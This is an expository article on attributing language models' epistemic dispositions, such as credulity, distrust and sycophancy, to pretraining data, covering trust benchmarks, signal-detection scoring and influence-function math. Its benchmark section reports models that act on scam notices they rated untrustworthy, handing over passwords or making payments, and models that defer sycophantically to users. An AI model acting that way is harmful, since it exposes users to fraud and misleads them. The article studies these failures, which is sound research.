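# Tracing a language model's epistemic dispositions back to its pretraining data

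## What it means to attribute a disposition to training data

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next. Its knowledge and manner come from training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to fit a very large body of text. Models differ in how they handle claims as well as in what they know. An epistemic disposition is a stable tendency in how a model forms, keeps or gives up beliefs. Credulity, for instance, is a readiness to accept a claim regardless of the evidence or the reliability of its source. Suspicion is a readiness to assume bad intent or deception where the evidence does not show it. Conspiratorial framing is a tendency to explain events by hidden coordination and concealed truth, whatever the topic. Sycophancy is a tendency to move towards a user's opinion, or drop an answer under pushback,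 when the user has given no new evidence.

Training data attribution means assigning part of a model's behaviour to particular training documents. Whether this works for a disposition, and not only for a remembered fact, depends on how models are made and on what "assigning" means.

### How developers make a model

A model's corpus is the text it learns to predict. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail how the corpus was built for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They filtered out spam, adult sites, very short pages and non-English text, which left 38.8 billion documents, and then removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion. They used classifiers to sort these by topic and quality, and drew more heavily on the pages that scored well. With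 other sources added, the final mix came to about 5.9 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) from 3.9 billion documents. Web pages made up 76% of it, academic PDFs 14%, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks 0.04%. A habit that someone traces to "the web" may therefore owe as much to how the team filtered and weighted the pages.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model repeatedly takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. No label marks a statement as true or a source as reliable. The model is trained to predict both hoaxes and their debunkings, and predicting them well requires learning how the writing of different sources, such as tabloids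 and courts, differs.

After the main pretraining run, developers often train on a smaller, selected mix of text, a phase they call midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any intermediate phase that is smaller than pretraining and larger than what follows. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens weighted towards code, mathematics and question answering. The team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning of the kind an assistant produces. A shorter run on long documents then completed the base model.

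A base model continues text without answering as anyone in particular. If a prompt opens like a conspiracist newsletter or an encyclopaedia entry, the model tends to continue in the same style. We can therefore describe its disposition only relative to a specified role. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, do this for AI safety with the term "alignment prior", meaning the distribution of well-behaved and badly behaved responses from which a base model draws when a prompt casts it as a given persona. The same approach can be used for the beliefs a model expresses as a given persona.

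Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised finetuning, the model imitates example conversations; in preference training, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers; and in reinforcement learning, it produces answers and receives a reward for good ones. These stages use far less text than pretraining. For an earlier model in the Olmo line, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, count 4,575 billion tokens of pretraining data, 34 billion of midtraining data and 1.6 billion of post-training data. Post-training therefore accounts for about one token in 2,900. It may still have a large effect, because data that comes later in training has more influence on the finished model, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*.

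Finding out when a disposition appeared requires checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive points in training. The Olmo team released all of its intermediate checkpoints. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) released one for each of the six stages described in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*. The leading commercial developers publish neither their training data nor their checkpoints, so outside researchers do most of this work on open models, which are generally smaller.

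### One false story and a habit of doubt

An imaginary misinformed model has learned a false story that a town's water board covered up a poisoning in 1987. It repeats the story when someone asks about the town, but when asked about a rail accident or a bank failure, it reports what the investigators found. A second imaginary model, the distrustful one, has never encountered the water-board story. It responds to any official explanation with doubt, asking who paid for the inquiry and what the official body left out.

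Psychologists make the same distinction in people. *Conspiracy Mentality* describes a relatively stable trait, the general tendency to believe in conspiracy theories, as distinct from belief in any one of them. *Measuring Individual Differences in Generic Beliefs in Conspiracy Theories Across Cultures* cites earlier work in which people who thought Princess Diana had faked her death were also more likely to think that someone had murdered her, even though the two theories contradict each other. It also notes that the tendency extends to theories that researchers made up. Made-up cases are useful with models too, because if the distrustful model doubts an official statement about an event that no document describes, it cannot be repeating a story about that event.

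A disposition also differs from a fact or a skill in that a model can have too much of it. A model can doubt too much as well as too little, whereas it can hardly be too good at arithmetic. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of "propensities", a model's systematic tendencies, on an ideal band with failure on both sides.

For attribution, the important difference between a fact and a disposition is where each sits in the corpus. A fact may rest on very little text. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) uses test facts that are each stated, on average, in 2.5 out of 19.6 million sentences. Someone looking for the origin of the water-board story knows what kind of sentence to look for, but no sentence states the distrustful model's habit. If the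 habit comes from the corpus, it may come from millions of forum threads, exposés, court reports and retractions, each of which has a tiny effect and many of which weaken the habit.

*Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for a controlled test of attribution. A filter must be able to separate the documents that carry the property from the rest, and the property must come from those particular documents, not from the interaction of many. A fact plausibly meets both conditions, but a disposition may meet neither.

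### The counterfactual

To attribute the distrustful model's habit to a set of documents is to claim that the habit would be weaker, or missing, had those documents been absent from training. *GUDA* (2026), a work on diffusion models, states this in the form a disposition needs, for a group of training examples instead of a single one. Let D be the whole corpus, G the group in question, and B a number that measures the behaviour. Then:

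effect of G = average B of models trained on D − average B of models trained on D without G

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* that such a quantity has no definite meaning until one specifies the behaviour, the intervention on the data, and the process used to train a model on the altered data. For the distrustful model, B might be the share of two hundred invented official statements that it calls doubtful. The intervention might be to delete every document that a classifier marks as conspiratorial, and the training process might be to pretrain from scratch and then repeat the post-training unchanged. Changing any of these three changes the quantity being estimated, even if every calculation is exact.

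The choice of intervention is not obvious. Deleting 9% of a corpus also leaves the model with less text to train on. When Tice and colleagues filtered out text about AI, they replaced it by drawing again from the remaining documents, which keeps the size constant but repeats some text. Giving documents slightly more weight is another intervention. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that an estimate of the effect of removing documents, reweighting them or replacing a mixture does not support conclusions about the other two. Adding up the scores of individual documents also does not give the effect of the group.

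Averaging over training runs matters because two runs on the same corpus give different models, since each has its own seed, the random starting point of the run. A difference no larger than the spread between seeds is noise. Averaging also makes the claim about a training recipe rather than one particular model. *MAGIC* (2025) uses the term single-model attribution for the other question, how one particular model would have turned out on different data. Biderman and colleagues complain that researchers often confuse the two questions. The answers can differ because documents seen later in training count for more. For dispositions, the question about the recipe is usually the right one, because a habit that appears with some seeds and not others can hardly be attributed to the corpus.

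### Five kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

The weakest evidence that training data gave a model a disposition is that the corpus contains text of the relevant kind. A crawl of billions of pages contains nearly every kind of text, and a model without the disposition may well have trained on the same pages. Finding conspiratorial threads in the data therefore does little to show that they made a model distrustful, since the data also includes official reports and rebuttals.

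Retrieval narrows the search to text that resembles what the model wrote. OLMoTrace takes an answer, finds the long and unusual word sequences in it that occur verbatim in the model's 3.2 billion training documents, and displays the documents that contain them. Its developers warn users not to treat these documents as causes of the answer. Matlin and colleagues call finding sources that support an output corroborative attribution, and finding what shaped the model contributive attribution. With dispositions, resemblance can badly mislead. "Officials have yet to explain" appears in both sober news reports and conspiracist blogs, so a match on the phrase does not show which kind of text shaped the model's disposition.

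An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training example were missing, without retraining the model. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) explains that retraining for each change to the data would take too much computation. A high influence score is better evidence than shared wording that an example affected the output, because it estimates that effect, though only approximately. Sindlinger and colleagues add that a document may score highly because of a feature that merely accompanies the property of interest. For example, a thread expressing distrust of a water board may rank high because it discusses water boards, not because it expresses distrust.

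Researchers can use finetuning to test the effect of training text directly instead of estimating it. They train an existing model further on distrustful documents and check whether it becomes distrustful on other topics. If it does, that amount of such text is enough to produce the habit in that model. The result doesn't show whether such text produced the same habit in a model that nobody finetuned.

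The strongest evidence comes from data ablation, which means pretraining matched models that differ only in whether the corpus includes certain documents. In a clear example of this design, Tice and colleagues pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each, varied only the text about AI, and gave every model identical post-training. If the distrustful habit disappears when the documents are removed, they were necessary for it, given everything else in the corpus. But this doesn't show whether their topic, tone or sources mattered. A null result is harder to interpret, because the model may learn the same habit from the remaining text.

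This ranking applies only to the question of whether certain documents gave a model a certain trait. Matlin and colleagues draw up a similar list but treat its entries as answers to different questions, not as steps everyone must take in order. A developer who only wants a less distrustful model can act on a successful ablation without knowing why it worked.

### Why finetuning a finished model is weaker evidence

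Much of the experimental evidence about beliefs comes from synthetic-document finetuning, in which researchers generate articles, reports and posts that all presuppose a chosen claim and train a finished model on them. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) calls this a shortcut. The faithful procedure would mix the documents into pretraining or midtraining and then run post-training as usual. This is slow because researchers must repeat post-training after every change to the documents before they can measure its effect. It is also expensive. Ettinger and colleagues put the computing cost of their 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, at two dollars per processor-hour. Each of the much smaller pretraining runs by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 processor-hours, or about $40,000 at the same rate.

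In pretraining, a distrustful document is mixed with trillions of other tokens, and post-training may later weaken or redirect what the model learned from it. With the finetuning shortcut, the model sees the document last, among thousands of others with the same theme. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) suggests that models may overfit to such uniform material, and questions whether they are good stand-ins for models that acquired a behaviour naturally.

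The finished model can also already write like a conspiracist, because its pretraining data included conspiracist writing. Further training on a few thousand distrustful documents may only make the model more likely to use a persona it learned in pretraining. The experiment would then show how easily that persona can be elicited, but not which pretraining text produced it.

Finally, finetuning can damage a model in ways that researchers could mistake for a finding. Nutter and colleagues imagine a model that is trained to lie about one subject and then lies about others. Nobody can tell from the finetuned model alone whether the lying has spread or is an artefact of the procedure. This problem is especially serious for epistemic dispositions, because one form of damage they describe, "reality drift", is treating fictional things as real, which an evaluator could easily mistake for credulity.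 As a compromise that takes less compute, Nutter and colleagues propose training on the documents at the base-model stage and adding the resulting change in parameters to the finished model. This approximates the faithful procedure but is not a new pretraining run.

### Rival explanations

Suppose a finished assistant does doubt official accounts. The corpus is only one suspect.

A disposition may also come from post-training. The example conversations may have contained praise for scepticism, or the people who compared answers may have preferred hedged ones. The natural check is to ask the base model and each later checkpoint the same questions. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies how firmly models hold a judgment, includes such a comparison between base models and their instruction-tuned versions.

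The habit may also come from the prompt. A model will express more doubt when told to act as an investigative reporter than when set up as a government help desk. *EigenBench* (2025) offers a way to separate the model's influence from the prompt's. It tests five models with each of five persona instructions and calculates how much of the variation in scores is explained by the model and how much by the persona. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compares nine models on eleven traits across five deployment contexts to see whether the models' ranking stays the same when the context changes.

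The way a disposition is measured can also affect the result. A model may pick "doubtful" because it was the first option, or because the test allowed no "I don't know". Tice and colleagues therefore put each question in eight formats, with both orders of the answers. A model's description of itself may also differ from its behavior, and *Mind the Gap* (2026) examines how the method of questioning affects that difference. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues raise the concern that tests of tendency often measure ability instead. For example, a model that accepts a forged letter as genuine will look credulous even if it only lacks the ability to tell the two apart.

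Comparing two pretraining runs that differ only in their corpus controls for many other influences, provided that both models get the same post-training, prompts and questions. A difference between the models that holds across seeds must then originate in the corpus. But unless the questions measure doubt, it could be a difference in reading skill or in the tendency to pick the first option.

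## How credulity and trust in sources are measured in a model

Before anyone can trace credulity to a set of documents, they need a number that rises when a model becomes more credulous and stays put when it merely becomes less knowledgeable, more obedient or worse at reading. The tests in use come close to this without quite reaching it. They differ in what the model reads, what counts as a failure and what else could cause one. (Sycophancy benchmarks, trust games and conspiracy questionnaires deal with neighbouring habits.)

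### Common falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception, on subjects including health, law and conspiracies. It is designed to elicit "imitative falsehoods", which are false answers a model gives because they are likely in its training text. For example, a model trained on a lot of text about mirrors has also been trained on the claim that breaking one brings seven years of bad luck. The test is unusually relevant to attribution because it is based on a guess about what the corpus contains.

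The best model, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, avoided falsehood on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. The largest in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest said it brings seven years of bad luck.

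Odd phrasing might have caused the larger models' errors. To check, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, and the larger models did better on these. Imitation is therefore the more likely explanation, although nobody tested it by removing the superstitions from the corpus and training again.

In TruthfulQA, an answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that answers "No comment" to all 817 questions gets a perfect truthfulness score. A high score can therefore come from knowledge, doubt or declining to answer. Lin and colleagues scored informativeness separately for this reason, and the best model they tested gave answers that were both true and informative only 21% of the time.

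The pattern with size has not lasted. In January 2025, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* reported that the most capable models now often score highest, and that scores seem to rise with size even among base models. The benchmark's creators explain that the score depends on both background knowledge and a "truthful orientation". Base models still score well below chat models of similar general ability, which the creators take as a sign that post-training improves the orientation. An assistant's TruthfulQA score therefore mixes the effects of its corpus and everything that came afterwards.

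Many people run the test as multiple choice, and its creators now recommend pairs of one true and one false answer, because longer lists let a model pick the odd one out. But surface features can still help identify the true answer in a pair. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a very simple classifier on six such features, including length and the number of negations, without showing it the questions. It sorted true answers from false with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Negations helped most, presumably because the true answer to a question about a myth is often a denial. Removing documents from the corpus could therefore change a model's score just by changing how readily the model writes "no" and "not".

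### Documents from good and bad sources

A test of trust works best with claims that no model was trained on. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) had GPT-4o write about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in seven styles. Three represented reliable sources: Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times and Wikipedia. The other four represented less reliable ones: Reddit, the anonymous forum 4chan, a fan fiction site and rambling conspiratorial documents of unknown origin. Each document had a web address, and they instructed the model being tested to discard untrustworthy sources.

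The first of three tasks gives a model a factual question, such as what an agency's budget is, along with fifteen irrelevant pages and one untrustworthy document that contains the answer. The model should decline to answer, but almost no models did. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 repeated the document's answer at least 99% of the time for every kind of source. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, repeating it 37% of the time when the source was 4chan and 71% when it was fan fiction.

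The second task adds a reliable document that gives a slightly different figure. On this task, o3 erred in at most 8% of cases for eleven of the twelve pairings of a reliable source with an unreliable one. Llama 3.3 70B, which does not reason at length before it answers, erred in 18% to 46% of cases. In the third task, the model writes a summary from one reliable and one unreliable document, and a second model checks whether the summary includes the unreliable document's fact. That fact appeared in 41% to 87% of o3's summaries and 5% to 67% of Gemini's, most often when the source was Reddit.

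The same model therefore looks wholly credulous in one task and discerning in the next. o3 can evidently rank the sources, but it still answers when the only answer available is a bad one. That could reflect credulity, a habit of helpfulness from post-training, or simple copying. The second task is the safer measure of trust because it compares sources directly, though it is easier than real life because a forum post and an encyclopaedia entry look so different. When Ahdritz and Kleiman paired Reuters articles with articles from unreliable news sites, GPT-4o's error rate was 29%, compared with an average of 20% on the invented documents. They suggest that models rely on style to tell sources apart because pretraining text is stripped of its origin, but they did not test this.

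An earlier study, Wan, Wallace and Klein's *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), suggests that style matters less. They collected real web paragraphs on disputed questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. The set for LLaMA-2 Chat, one of the models they tested, had 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs. They gave the model one paragraph that supported "yes" and one that supported "no", and computed each paragraph's win rate, the share of these pairings in which the model adopted its answer. Opening a paragraph with a sentence saying that it was about the question raised its win rate substantially. Adding scientific references had little effect on the win rate or even lowered it. Because the model did not see web addresses, win rate is more a measure of which text persuades a model than of which sources it trusts. A preference for relevant text is also not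 a fault in itself, because a paragraph may win by answering the question more plainly.

### How far a source moves an answer

A model that picks a newspaper's figure over a stranger's may simply have found that figure more plausible. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, deal with this by asking twice. They built 7,440 pairs of conflicting tables about fictional people, buildings and events, and asked 13 open models which value was right, first without sources and then with invented sources attached. Their measure is the change in the probability of one answer, A:

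source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.55 when neither table has a source. If that rises to 0.75 when A is attributed to a government registry and the alternative to a social media user, the source preference is +0.20. Averaging over both orders of the tables cancels any bias toward whichever comes first.

Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. All 13 tended to favour sources with a larger readership or following. But the ranking reversed when one social media user's table appeared twice against a single government table, with every model shifting toward the repeated value, by 30 percentage points on average. When two different users backed a value in one shared table, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the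 government's value. The models were responding to repeated text, not to the number of people backing a value. A test in which the unreliable claim appears more often than the reliable one will therefore overstate a model's trust in unreliable sources.

Three of the 13 models are from an earlier generation of Olmo, whose training data is public, so researchers could in principle look for the documents behind their preferences. The format also pushes these three strongly toward giving an opinion. When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", the sensible choice for two unsourced tables, the Olmo models gave it a probability of about 1% or less.

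Tests with invented sources can't measure what a model has learned about real ones. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called Learn2Discern, which uses 132 real news sites with published reliability ratings. The model first answers a question with a number. The test then attributes a figure to one of the sites, equal to the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three, and the model answers again. "Source discernment" is the rank correlation between how much the model changes its answer and how reliable the site is. A value of 1 would mean that the model always changes its answer more for a more reliable site, and 0 that reliability makes no difference.

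Across 13 models and nearly 670,000 trials, source discernment ranged from 0.02 to 0.06. Pooling questions whose answers are on very different scales could hide a real effect, but a comparison matched by question gave a similar result. In that comparison, models changed their answers more for the more reliable site 51% to 52% of the time. A site's popularity had about twice as much effect as its reliability, though both effects were small. Larger and newer models resisted false claims better but did not show better source discernment. GPT-5 kept 92% of its correct answers when a site contradicted them, yet its source discernment was 0.03.

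A model can fail such a test by rating the sites' reliability inaccurately, or by rating it accurately but not applying those ratings to its answers. To separate these failures, Ashkinaze and colleagues had models rate each site before answering again. The models' ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published ones, so they were only moderately accurate. The size of the changes in the models' answers correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings, so they applied those ratings only in part.

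These failures call for different searches of the pretraining data. If a model misrates a newspaper, the data may have contained too little about that newspaper, which is close to a missing fact. If the model rates the newspaper correctly but doesn't use the rating when it answers, the problem is a habit, and adding more text about newspapers may not fix it.

### Trust that depends on the subject

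A single trust score also can't show whether a model trusts a source more on some subjects than on others. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) found that trust varied by subject in six models. One study attributed meaningless New Age statements either to a physicist or to a spiritual leader. People in 24 countries rated the physicist more credible (4.34 versus 3.69 on a seven-point scale). The models mostly favoured the spiritual leader, but mostly switched to the physicist when Guan rewrote the same meaningless statements in the vocabulary of physics. In a second study, a trusted expert called the mechanism behind a belief "a mystery". People's confidence fell by 0.61 points for religious beliefs and 1.13 for scientific ones. When models were told to answer as those same people, their confidence fell by at most 0.25 points for religious beliefs and by 1.0 to 1.6 for scientific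 ones.

Guan's third study replaces social roles with a track record. In a fictional village, one forecaster has predicted the river level correctly in 18 weeks out of 20 and another in 10. Each endorses explanations of local events, some natural (goat pens cause the summer fever) and some spiritual (the spirits of the burial ground cause it). In five of the six models, belief in a natural explanation was 18 to 30 points higher, out of 100, when the better forecaster endorsed it than when the weaker one did. For spiritual explanations, the difference was at most 6 points.

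That looks like a limit on trust, but the models had given the spiritual explanations almost no credence to begin with (0 to 7 points), so an endorsement may have had little belief to strengthen. Guan therefore told the models to answer as lifelong villagers in a world where spirits exist. The gap then vanished in Qwen3.5-27B, so its low number had reflected a low starting point. The gap persisted in the other four models, where the limit on trust is apparently real. Guan considers two possible origins for this limit: pretraining, because religious writing often treats mystery as fitting, and post-training, because developers often train assistants to be respectful about faith. Guan did not compare base models with finished ones, which would help to decide between the two.

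### Stated distrust and actual behaviour

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask the model for a rating, but ratings predict its behaviour poorly. Wan and colleagues found little correlation between how convincing a model rated a paragraph and how often its answer agreed with that paragraph over a conflicting one. Schuster and colleagues asked models which of two sources was more credible, and in 38 of 195 comparisons the answer was the opposite of the preference the model had shown when choosing between tables.

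Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief*, extended the comparison to actions. They wrote 196 false notices containing requests to hand over a password, make a payment or change a schedule, and paired each with a legitimate notice from the same fictional organisation. Five models rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7, then received a user's request to act on it and simulated tools for doing so. The models still took the harmful action for between 27% (Gemini-3.6-Flash) and 99% (Qwen3-14B) of the notices they had rated 3 or lower.

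Much of this behavior may be obedience to the user. When the user merely forwarded the notice and asked the assistant to handle it appropriately, harmful actions fell to 54% of their former level, and legitimate ones fell by a similar proportion. Adding obvious signs of a scam lowered the credibility ratings by about one point but reduced the rate of harmful actions by less than five percentage points. The model also had no way to check many of the notices about schedules. The rate of harmful actions therefore reflects how readily a model does what its user wants more than it reflects what the model believes.

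Asking a model for a rating also changes the outcome. When Kanaan and colleagues left out the rating, the rate of harmful actions rose by an average of 15 percentage points. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that asking for a rating improved source discernment, so their figures for models that rated each site first call for the same caution. Anyone comparing two pretrained models would do better to collect ratings and actions in separate conversations.

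### Base models and familiar questions

The effect of a corpus should be easiest to see in a base model, before post-training obscures it. But nearly all the results so far, apart from the original TruthfulQA experiments, come from post-trained assistants. A base model may continue a question with another question, or with the rest of an imaginary exam paper, instead of answering it.

A model that writes its own answer and ignores the required format is marked wrong even if it has learned the answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual workaround, in which the tester puts several solved examples in the prompt and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. *OLMES* (2024) describes two ways to do this. The tester can show labelled options and score the letter, or score the text of each answer separately. The results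 can differ enough that a score reported without these details is hard to interpret.

Comparing a base model with its finished version is harder still, because the two usually get different prompts. In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (2026), base models complete a statement while instruction-tuned models answer a direct question. The sycophancy tests in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) use a plain question-and-answer layout for base checkpoints and discard outputs in which the model writes its own questions. If this removes many more answers from one checkpoint than from another, the remaining answers may not be comparable.

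Some of these measures work better than others on base models. Source preference can be measured in a base model because it requires only the probabilities of two answers. The first SMeL task requires the model to obey an instruction to abstain, and *Beyond Belief* requires it to call a tool, so a base model could fail both regardless of its attitude to sources. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that in five families of open models, every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt and ranked sources in the same order as the finished models trained from it. This suggests that the ranking comes from pretraining, but it doesn't show which documents are responsible.

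Familiar questions can also distort the measurement. TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, and its creators note that developers may use it, or questions like it, as a target in post-training. The risk is greater in an ablation, because deleting conspiratorial documents from a corpus also deletes statements of the myths that TruthfulQA asks about, and perhaps the rebuttals printed beside them. The score would then change because the model had lost particular facts, even if its credulity had not changed. Using invented agencies and villages avoids this, although Ahdritz and Kleiman noticed that models occasionally suspected the material was fictional.

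### Two models with the same score

Even a test free of all these faults can hide a disposition if it reports only accuracy. Suppose the imaginary distrustful model and a credulous one both read 200 invented official statements, each with a short file of evidence. The evidence supports 100 of the statements and contradicts the other 100. The models reply "believe" or "doubt" to each statement.

| Model | Supported statements believed | Contradicted statements believed | Correct replies out of 200 |
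|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| Distrustful | 50 | 10 | 140 |

Both models score 70%. The credulous model gets there by believing 140 of the 200 statements, and the distrustful model by believing only 60.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates what accuracy runs together. Let H be the share of supported statements that a model believes and F the share of contradicted ones. The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0, z(0.9) = 1.28 and z(0.1) = −1.28. Then:

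discrimination d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Discrimination is 1.28 for both models, so they distinguish good statements from bad equally well. The criterion is −0.64 for the credulous model and +0.64 for the distrustful one. If deleting a set of documents turned the first model into the second, a researcher who looked only at accuracy would report that the documents had no effect.

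A test containing only false statements misleads in the other direction. The distrustful model would fail on 10% and the credulous one on 50%, and a model that believed nothing would get a perfect score. In a real case, Kanaan and colleagues found that a simple warning about misinformation cut Gemini-3.6-Flash's harmful actions from 29% to 7%, but also cut the share of legitimate requests it carried out from 89% to 48%. In their tests of credibility ratings, even an unrelated message placed before the task made LLaMA-3.1-8B more doubtful, shifting c by about 0.3, but hardly changed its ability to tell genuine items from generated ones.

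The criterion measures a model's overall level of doubt, but not how that doubt varies by source. To test whether the distrustful model doubts officials in particular, a researcher could attribute the same 200 statements first to a public inquiry and then to a private individual, and calculate c for each source.

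## Influence functions: estimating what one document contributed

An influence function estimates what a single document, such as one forum thread, contributed to the distrustful model, using a calculation on the finished model instead of a new pretraining run. The method comes from 1970s statistics, where it measured how much a single observation shifts an estimate.

### The parts of the formula

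Suppose the distrustful model answers an invented ministry statement with "That leaves a lot unexplained", and a researcher wants to know how much the forum thread contributed to this answer. Researchers call the prompt and answer under study the query.

The calculation uses two gradients, each a list with one number for each parameter of the model. The gradient of the query gives the rate at which the log-probability of the answer rises as each parameter increases, and the gradient of the training example gives the corresponding rate for the penalty on the thread. Training on the thread pushes every parameter in the direction that lowers this penalty.

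Comparing the two lists directly would show whether a push towards the thread is also a push towards the answer, but not how much the other documents limit the resulting movement. To account for that limit, influence functions use the Hessian, a square table with a row and a column for every parameter. It describes how sharply the average penalty over the whole corpus curves as the parameters move. Where the curve is steep, a small movement soon makes the model worse at predicting other documents, so the same push shifts the parameters less than it would where the curve is shallow. Multiplying a push by the inverse of the Hessian, which is the equivalent for tables of dividing by a number, converts it into a movement.

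Let θ stand for the parameters, f(θ) for the log-probability of the answer, L(z, θ) for the penalty on the thread z, and H for the Hessian. The symbol ∇ means "gradient of". At the end of ideal training, the pushes from all documents cancel out. Now give the thread a little extra weight, ε. Its push upsets the balance, and the parameters move by some amount Δθ until the resistance of the corpus cancels it:

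HΔθ + ε∇L(z, θ) = 0, so Δθ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ)

To find the effect on the answer, multiply this movement by the query's gradient, entry by entry, and add up the results (the raised T below stands for this operation). Dividing by ε gives the effect per unit of weight:

influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

A positive influence means that more weight on the thread makes the answer more likely. In a corpus of n documents, each has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing the thread means setting ε to −1/n:

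estimated change in f after removal = −(1/n) × influence of z on f

### A worked case with four numbers

The smallest possible model has one parameter, θ, and its corpus is the four numbers 0, 0, 0 and 4. The penalty on a number x is the squared error, (θ − x)². The best θ is the average, 1. If we remove the 4 and fit again, the best θ is 0.

If the quantity of interest is θ itself, the query's gradient is 1. At θ = 1, the gradient of the penalty on the 4 is 2 × (1 − 4) = −6, and the Hessian of the average penalty is 2. The influence of the 4 is therefore −1 × ½ × (−6) = 3, and the estimated change in θ after removing it is −¼ × 3 = −0.75. This gives an estimated θ of 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, compared with the true value of 0.

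The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the shift, because it uses the curvature from all four numbers. Removing the 4 lowers the curvature from 2 to 1.5, because each number contributes a quarter of it. The shift in θ is the push from removing the 4, which is 6/4 = 1.5, divided by the curvature. Dividing by 1.5 gives the true shift of 1, while dividing by 2 gives the formula's estimate of 0.75.

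With more data, one number contributes a smaller share of the resistance, so the estimate is more accurate. For an average of n numbers, the estimated shift is (n − 1)/n of the true one. If the corpus is 3,999 zeros and a single 4, the best θ is 0.001, and the formula predicts that removing the 4 will move it to 0.00000025, when the true value is 0. The error falls from 25% of the true shift to 0.025%. More data helps only when estimating the effect of single documents, since removing a quarter of the numbers at once brings back the 25% error at any corpus size.

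### Why a language model fits the formula badly

The toy model has one best θ, and we can find it exactly. Many settings of a language model's parameters fit the corpus about equally well, and developers stop training before the penalty reaches its lowest point. The Hessian may then have no inverse, because computing one would require dividing by zero.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, use the standard fix. They replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, a related matrix that never has negative curvature, and add a small constant, called damping, to the curvature in every direction. Damping makes the matrix invertible but shrinks the estimates. In the toy case, a damping of 2 would halve the estimated shift to 0.375.

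With this repair, the result approximates the effect of adjusting the finished model to fit the document slightly better or worse, while keeping its parameters and its outputs on other text close to what they were. It no longer approximates a model trained without the document. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against this local adjustment, not against retraining. They expect the method to miss moments in training when a model reorganises how it represents things. If a habit of doubt formed at such a moment, perhaps when the model first learned to distinguish tabloids from courts, a calculation on the finished model could easily overlook the documents that contributed to it.

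### Cheaper substitutes for the Hessian

A model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, so every practical method uses a substitute. The crudest is gradient similarity, which leaves the Hessian out and scores a document by how closely its gradient aligns with the query's. It needs only one gradient per document, but it ignores how much a parameter change in a given direction would raise the loss on the rest of the corpus.

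Chang and colleagues developed TrackStar to cover a whole pretraining corpus. It rescales each entry of the gradient by its typical size and compresses the billions of entries to 65,536 by random projection. It then estimates curvature from how the compressed gradients vary together, downweighting about a thousand directions that the queries share. Without this downweighting, passages that merely resemble the question's template rank near the top. Finally, TrackStar scales every gradient to the same length, because long, irrelevant passages otherwise dominate the rankings. Since this scaling discards the size of each document's gradient, the scores can rank documents but can't estimate how much the answer would change without a given document.

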